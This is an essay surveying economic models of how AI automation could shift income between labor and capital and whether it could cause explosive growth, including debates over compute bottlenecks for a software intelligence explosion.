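In the extreme scenario, AI fully automates 27% of the tasks that workers used to do and helps workers with another 3%. If the automated tasks still cost the same, 27% of labor's 60% share of income would move to capital, or about 16 percentage points. But AI cuts their cost by more than half, and because tasks are gross complements, firms don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Spending on these tasks falls by a third, so only 11 points move. Capital also becomes scarcer and more expensive, which adds four points. The capital share rises from 40% to about 55%.

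Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy grows by 32%, so total labor income hardly changes. Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain in output. The average wage rises by nearly 10%, but fewer people have jobs. The study assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people in this scenario. From 1947 to 1987, however, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones, and they ran at about half that rate over the next thirty years.

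The wage result depends heavily on how fast people can build capital. If a 1% rise in capital's rental cost brings only 1% more capital, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% lower than without AI. If capital is available without limit at an unchanged cost, the wage is 30.1% higher. The labor share varies much less, from 41% to 49%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their middle value for this supply response is higher than past saving over five years would suggest. They chose it because companies can raise money for computing equipment worldwide and build it in a year or two. That is reasonable for chips but less obviously so for power supply. I therefore trust the direction of the labor share more than the direction of the wage.

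The study also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would probably reduce the large wage gains for electricians and other manual workers. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objected that the study calculates GDP without accounting for whether people who lose their income can still buy what firms produce. A fall in spending could push unemployment above the figures in the table.

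### Would almost all income go to capital?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Capital accumulation has so far tended to correct itself, since more capital raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Besides the estimates of σ, they give two reasons to think capital could not easily replace labor in the past. Inventors have mostly tried to save labor, which makes little sense unless labor is the bottleneck. And if capital could already replace labor easily, each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, but rich economies have grown at a fairly steady pace.

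Once AI and robots can replace labor in general, this correction stops working. Capital keeps earning a good return no matter how much of it there is, and its share of income approaches 100%. Inequality would then depend on who owns capital. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything, is 0.42 for American income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public stocks. Rich people also tend to save more and have access to better investments, so the gap would keep growing. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

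Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but argues that a rising share need not approach 100%. It would do so only if people kept accumulating capital forever, which they would do only if the return on capital always covered depreciation and the reward savers want for waiting.

A numerical example supports this objection. Suppose capital is worth 3.5 years of output and earns 40% of income, a gross return of 11.4%. Suppose AI then raises σ to 2 and changes nothing else. If owners need a 9% return to keep investing, accumulation stops when the capital share reaches about 51%. But if AI also makes capital three times as productive, the return never falls below about 14%, so accumulation doesn't stop. Trammell and Patel's conclusion therefore requires both easy substitution and sufficiently productive capital. That level of productivity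 is plausible for machines that can build more machines.

Albrecht's point about obsolescence seems weaker to me. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year to obsolescence, investors need a return of about 33%. But it loses that value because newer equipment does the same work for less, and as the price of hardware falls, the rent it has to earn falls too. The obsolescence would also end if progress stopped.

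Scarce land could also limit accumulation, but it wouldn't necessarily protect workers. Trammell and Korinek show that if land keeps a fixed 5% of income and technology continues to improve, the capital share rises toward 95% and labor's share goes to zero. Wages can stay positive even then. In the standard model with perfect substitution, a worker produces as much as before and earns the same wage, and labor's share goes to zero only because other income grows. This contradicts Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labor worthless.

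Albrecht's objection to the tax is more convincing for the transition. If savers require a certain after-tax return, a tax on capital leads them to save less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it. Workers then have less capital to work with and earn lower wages. Once machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the wage no longer depends on the amount of capital, so the tax no longer lowers wages in this way, though it could still slow growth.

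### Would people still pay for human work?

People may want some things, such as live music, sports or childcare, because a person provides them. Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society might reserve for people, such as priest or judge, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) shows that even a mild preference for human work could be enough to direct most spending to it. In the paper's example, machine-made goods can give a person up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only up to one, and each additional unit of either adds less than the one before. If each person gets one unit of human services, the share of spending that goes to those services rises from 9% with one unit of machine-made goods to 52% with five and 99% with ten. The share rises because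 people become so well supplied with machine-made goods that they will pay almost nothing for more, while human services stay scarce.

Many standard models exclude this possibility because they assume that the same technology produces machines and consumer goods. But robots might build all the robots while people still want human performers.

Trammell nevertheless thinks that the labor share will probably approach zero. Beaches, historical artifacts and patented products would stay scarce along with human services, and their owners could collect the income instead of workers. Spending on weapons, lawsuits or marketing may also stay high however cheap these become, because buyers want to have more than their rivals. And some people may never run out of uses for machine-made goods, for example if they want to fund philanthropy or live longer.

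The argument I find most persuasive is that attending a human performance takes time. If machines offer much better ways to spend an evening, people might not go to a concert even if the ticket were free. Human performance also starts from a small base. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. A large shift in demand is still possible, since nobody knows what people would want in a much richer world. But even a high labor share might not help most workers, because a few star performers could receive most of it.

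## Whether AI can make growth explosive

Economists call growth explosive when it is many times faster than the roughly 2% a year of the past century, or when it keeps accelerating. The most direct way to speed up growth would be to keep adding machines, and σ determines how much faster that can make it.

### What capital can do on its own

If σ is below one, capital alone runs into a ceiling. The exponent p in the CES formula is then negative, so the capital term shrinks toward zero as capital grows, and output ends up depending only on labor's term. That term's current weight is the labor share, so the ceiling is

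highest possible output ÷ current output = (1 ÷ labor share)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With a labor share of 60% and σ = 0.5, unlimited capital would raise output by at most 67%. This ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches one, to 3.3 times current output at σ = 0.7 and 99 times at σ = 0.9, so plausible estimates of σ imply anything from a modest gain to an enormous one. In practice, nobody could save enough to get near the higher ceilings. At σ = 0.9, a thousand times as much capital raises output only about ninefold.

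When σ is above one, adding capital can raise output without limit, but that isn't enough for lasting growth. With σ = 1.25 and fixed technology, output per unit of capital falls toward 1% of today's level as capital accumulates (the capital share of 40% raised to the fifth power). Suppose capital is worth three years of output and wears out at 5% a year, and people save 20% of output. Saving today then adds 6.7% a year to the capital stock, which more than covers the wear. If output per unit of capital fell to 1% of today's level, saving would add less than 0.1% a year, so growth would stop long before that point. To keep growth going through saving alone, machines would first have to become about 70 times as productive, or about five times as productive if σ were 2.

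### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower-improving sectors expand, a pattern known as Baumol's cost disease. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show how a task elasticity below one produces it. When machines make some goods very cheap, people buy more of them, but not enough to offset the lower price. Spending shifts to whatever is still expensive, and overall growth comes to depend on how fast productivity improves there. Computers have become roughly 100 billion times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated.

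Automation counteracts the cost disease by moving tasks with slow productivity growth to machines. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With a task elasticity of 0.5, this has the same effect as making every worker about 2% more productive each year. Growth can stay steady indefinitely while the share of tasks that need people falls toward zero. In a simulation of this case by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income settles at about a third. Workers receive the rest because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

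This may help explain how a long history of automation could leave growth fairly constant. But the balance depends on automation being the only kind of technical progress. If other technology improves too, and automation is just fast enough to hold capital's share constant, growth speeds up.

### When automated research leads to a singularity

Automating research has a stronger effect on growth than automating production, because research improves the technology that does the research. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of singularity. In the milder kind, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at any given time. In the extreme kind, income becomes infinite by a particular date.

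Full automation of production leads to the milder kind. Output becomes proportional to capital, so each improvement in technology permanently raises the growth rate. Full automation of research can lead to the extreme kind. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year at first, and its growth rate doubles every time technology quadruples. Technology then quadruples in 50 years, again in the next 25 and the next 12.5, and becomes infinite after 100. No real economy could do this, so the result is best read as growth that accelerates until something outside the model stops it. This acceleration also requires research effort to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find, because otherwise even fully automated research slows down.

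If machines can do only part of the work, the outcome depends on the task elasticity:

- **Below one:** automating some research tasks gives a one-time boost. Steadily automating more of them raises the growth rate, but human researchers remain the bottleneck and growth doesn't explode.
- **Exactly one:** automating half of the tasks in both production and research can be enough for a singularity, if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.
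- **Above one:** ordinary capital accumulation could cause a singularity even without AI. This is one reason Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below one the natural case.

Even an AI that could do all cognitive work might not cause explosive growth if physical tasks are essential. Power plants, for example, have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve.

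### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much automation has contributed to productivity growth so far. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks for several American industries and for private business as a whole, and rate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. In private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, as they assume, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

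These figures are quite uncertain. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave six weeks earlier, put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines improve as fast as they have in private business overall, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

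Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

feedback = [growth in people's task productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − task elasticity)] ÷ initial growth of total output

Growth explodes if the feedback is above one. In the slow simulation, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year (the automation rate) and the task elasticity is 0.3, which puts the feedback just under one. Either of two changes alone would push it above one. Raising the automation rate to 4%, as in the computer industry, would give a feedback of about 2, and raising the task elasticity to 0.5 would give 1.3.

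Jones and Tonetti also consider what would happen if AI suddenly became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they assume earns a third of income. Output would rise by less than a fifth, because everything else would stay scarce. That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining human tasks and double the labor there, output would rise by nearly half.

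Critics think automation is too slow in these simulations. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the task elasticity stops mattering once no essential task needs a person. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the dispute is mainly about when that will happen. Their historical data end between 2017 and 2023 and reveal little about recent AI. But a date as early as 2030 depends on robot hardware, and fast progress on software tasks is weak evidence about hardware.

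Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that companies have a strong incentive to direct research at bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas instead improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion. Targeted research would probably remove the last bottlenecks sooner.

### Would the data give a warning?

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. The main question was how easily information technology can replace other inputs. *Failed Singularity Model* (Overcoming Bias) describes an example from the paper's 2015 version, in which the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor is 1.25 and capital's productivity rises by 10% a year. In that example, capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, even though technology improves at a constant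 pace.

The data contradicted four of the six predictions in that version. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing when it should have been accelerating. Capital's share was rising, as predicted, but too slowly to suggest a singularity this century.

Jones and Tonetti report that capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace, it would take about another 150 years to reach 100%. They also report that computers' share of income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power became far more plentiful. An elasticity below one predicts such a fall, but the figures mostly predate the recent boom in AI data centers.

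These tests may give little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, capital's share can stay near 37% while income goes to infinity. In their slow simulation, economies heading for explosive growth look the same for 75 years as those heading for stagnation.

### Why some forecasters expect explosive growth

Forecasters can take explosive growth seriously without assuming that tasks are easy to substitute. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), models of AI-driven growth, including Tom Davidson's, typically set the task elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67. GATE, from the research organization Epoch AI, uses 0.61.

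In these models, explosive growth comes from automating all or nearly all tasks. Investors can then build more workers just as they build more machines. Doubling the machines, including the AI workers, doubles output even without better technology, and the additional research also improves technology. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar argument in 2023.

Nearly complete automation can also produce very fast growth for a while, even if it never becomes complete. When capital is plentiful, the ceiling on output is proportional to

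(share of tasks that need people)^(−1/(1 − task elasticity))

If the share of tasks that still need workers falls from 20% to 5%, and workers move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling on income rises 7-fold at a task elasticity of 0.3, 16-fold at 0.5 and 35-fold at 0.61. A 16-fold rise over 20 years is growth of about 15% a year. Bottlenecks that rule out infinite income can still allow decades of explosive growth if automation is fast and people can build enough machines.

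These models base the task elasticity on aggregate estimates of σ, which tends to be higher than the task elasticity, so 0.61 may be too high. But an elasticity estimated today reflects current products and ways of working. People could redesign both around what machines do well, which would loosen the bottlenecks over time. Current elasticities also don't show which tasks will still need people.

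### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

A feedback loop could start inside AI companies long before machines can do most jobs. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, better AI provides more and better researchers, who improve AI further. Computing power takes longer to expand, and whether the loop can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips depends partly on the research elasticity. This elasticity measures how easily researchers' labor, human or AI, can replace the computing power used for experiments.

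Economists who study this use the same CES formula as before:

research effort = [γC^p + (1 − γ)R^p]^(1/p), where p = (research elasticity − 1)/research elasticity

C is computing power for experiments, R is researchers' labor, and γ is a weight between zero and one. The ceiling works the same way, except that researchers become unlimited and computing power stays fixed. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson considers p = −0.2, or a research elasticity of 0.83. Unlimited AI researchers would then speed up progress about 30 times. If computing power and labor start with equal shares of the cost, an elasticity of 0.5 would only allow the speed of progress to double.

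Davidson thinks the limit is probably higher than 30. The ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and if the elasticity were low, one of the two should have become a severe bottleneck by now. Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Both arguments are weaker if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, since those models keep growing.

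Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the research elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured the rise in research computing power per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means computing power and labor substitute easily for each other in research.

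They then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses to train its models. The estimate fell to −0.10, effectively zero, which would make additional researchers useless without more experiments. The results differ because the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose more than wages did. Computing became much cheaper, but the amount needed to train a frontier model grew even faster.

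In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity above one allows a software-only explosion if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below one, an explosion requires progress to become so much easier as software improves that human researchers alone could have caused one, which they find implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing power was always a third of training computing power. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when it changes. The estimate of 2.58 also assumes, like many estimates of σ, that technology did not shift the balance between the inputs. If research came to need more computing power for technical reasons, the method would count this as substitution. Calculating computing prices differently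 moves the estimate below one, to 0.89.

Tadepalli asks whether a fixed number of chips could supply enough AI labor. For that, AI has to take over the remaining research tasks fast enough, and the computing power it needs for each task has to fall fast enough. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, developers spread the same chips over more work. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli does not intend this as the probability of an explosion. The task elasticity accounts for about 2% of the uncertainty, and the pace of efficiency gains for 45%. The analysis leaves out experiments, and a shortage of computing power for them would be a further obstacle.

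There is now some direct evidence that better judgment can save computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran every experiment on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

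That result is consistent with any research elasticity, because a researcher with better judgment is like a chip that runs 2.3 times as fast. The elasticity depends on how much computing power a company can save by adding research labor of the same quality, and how soon those savings run out. Measuring it would require varying the amounts of labor and computing power separately. Single-chip experiments also can't show whether their findings hold for frontier models, which matters for choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

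The trend in TasteVal may matter more than the 2.3. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this continued and carried over to frontier research, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments, and progress could speed up even with a research elasticity near zero. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of an explosion driven only by better research judgment rose from 51% to 88%. However, the models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models' ability to match an expert with less computing power is evidently improving much faster than their ability to surpass the expert with the same amount.
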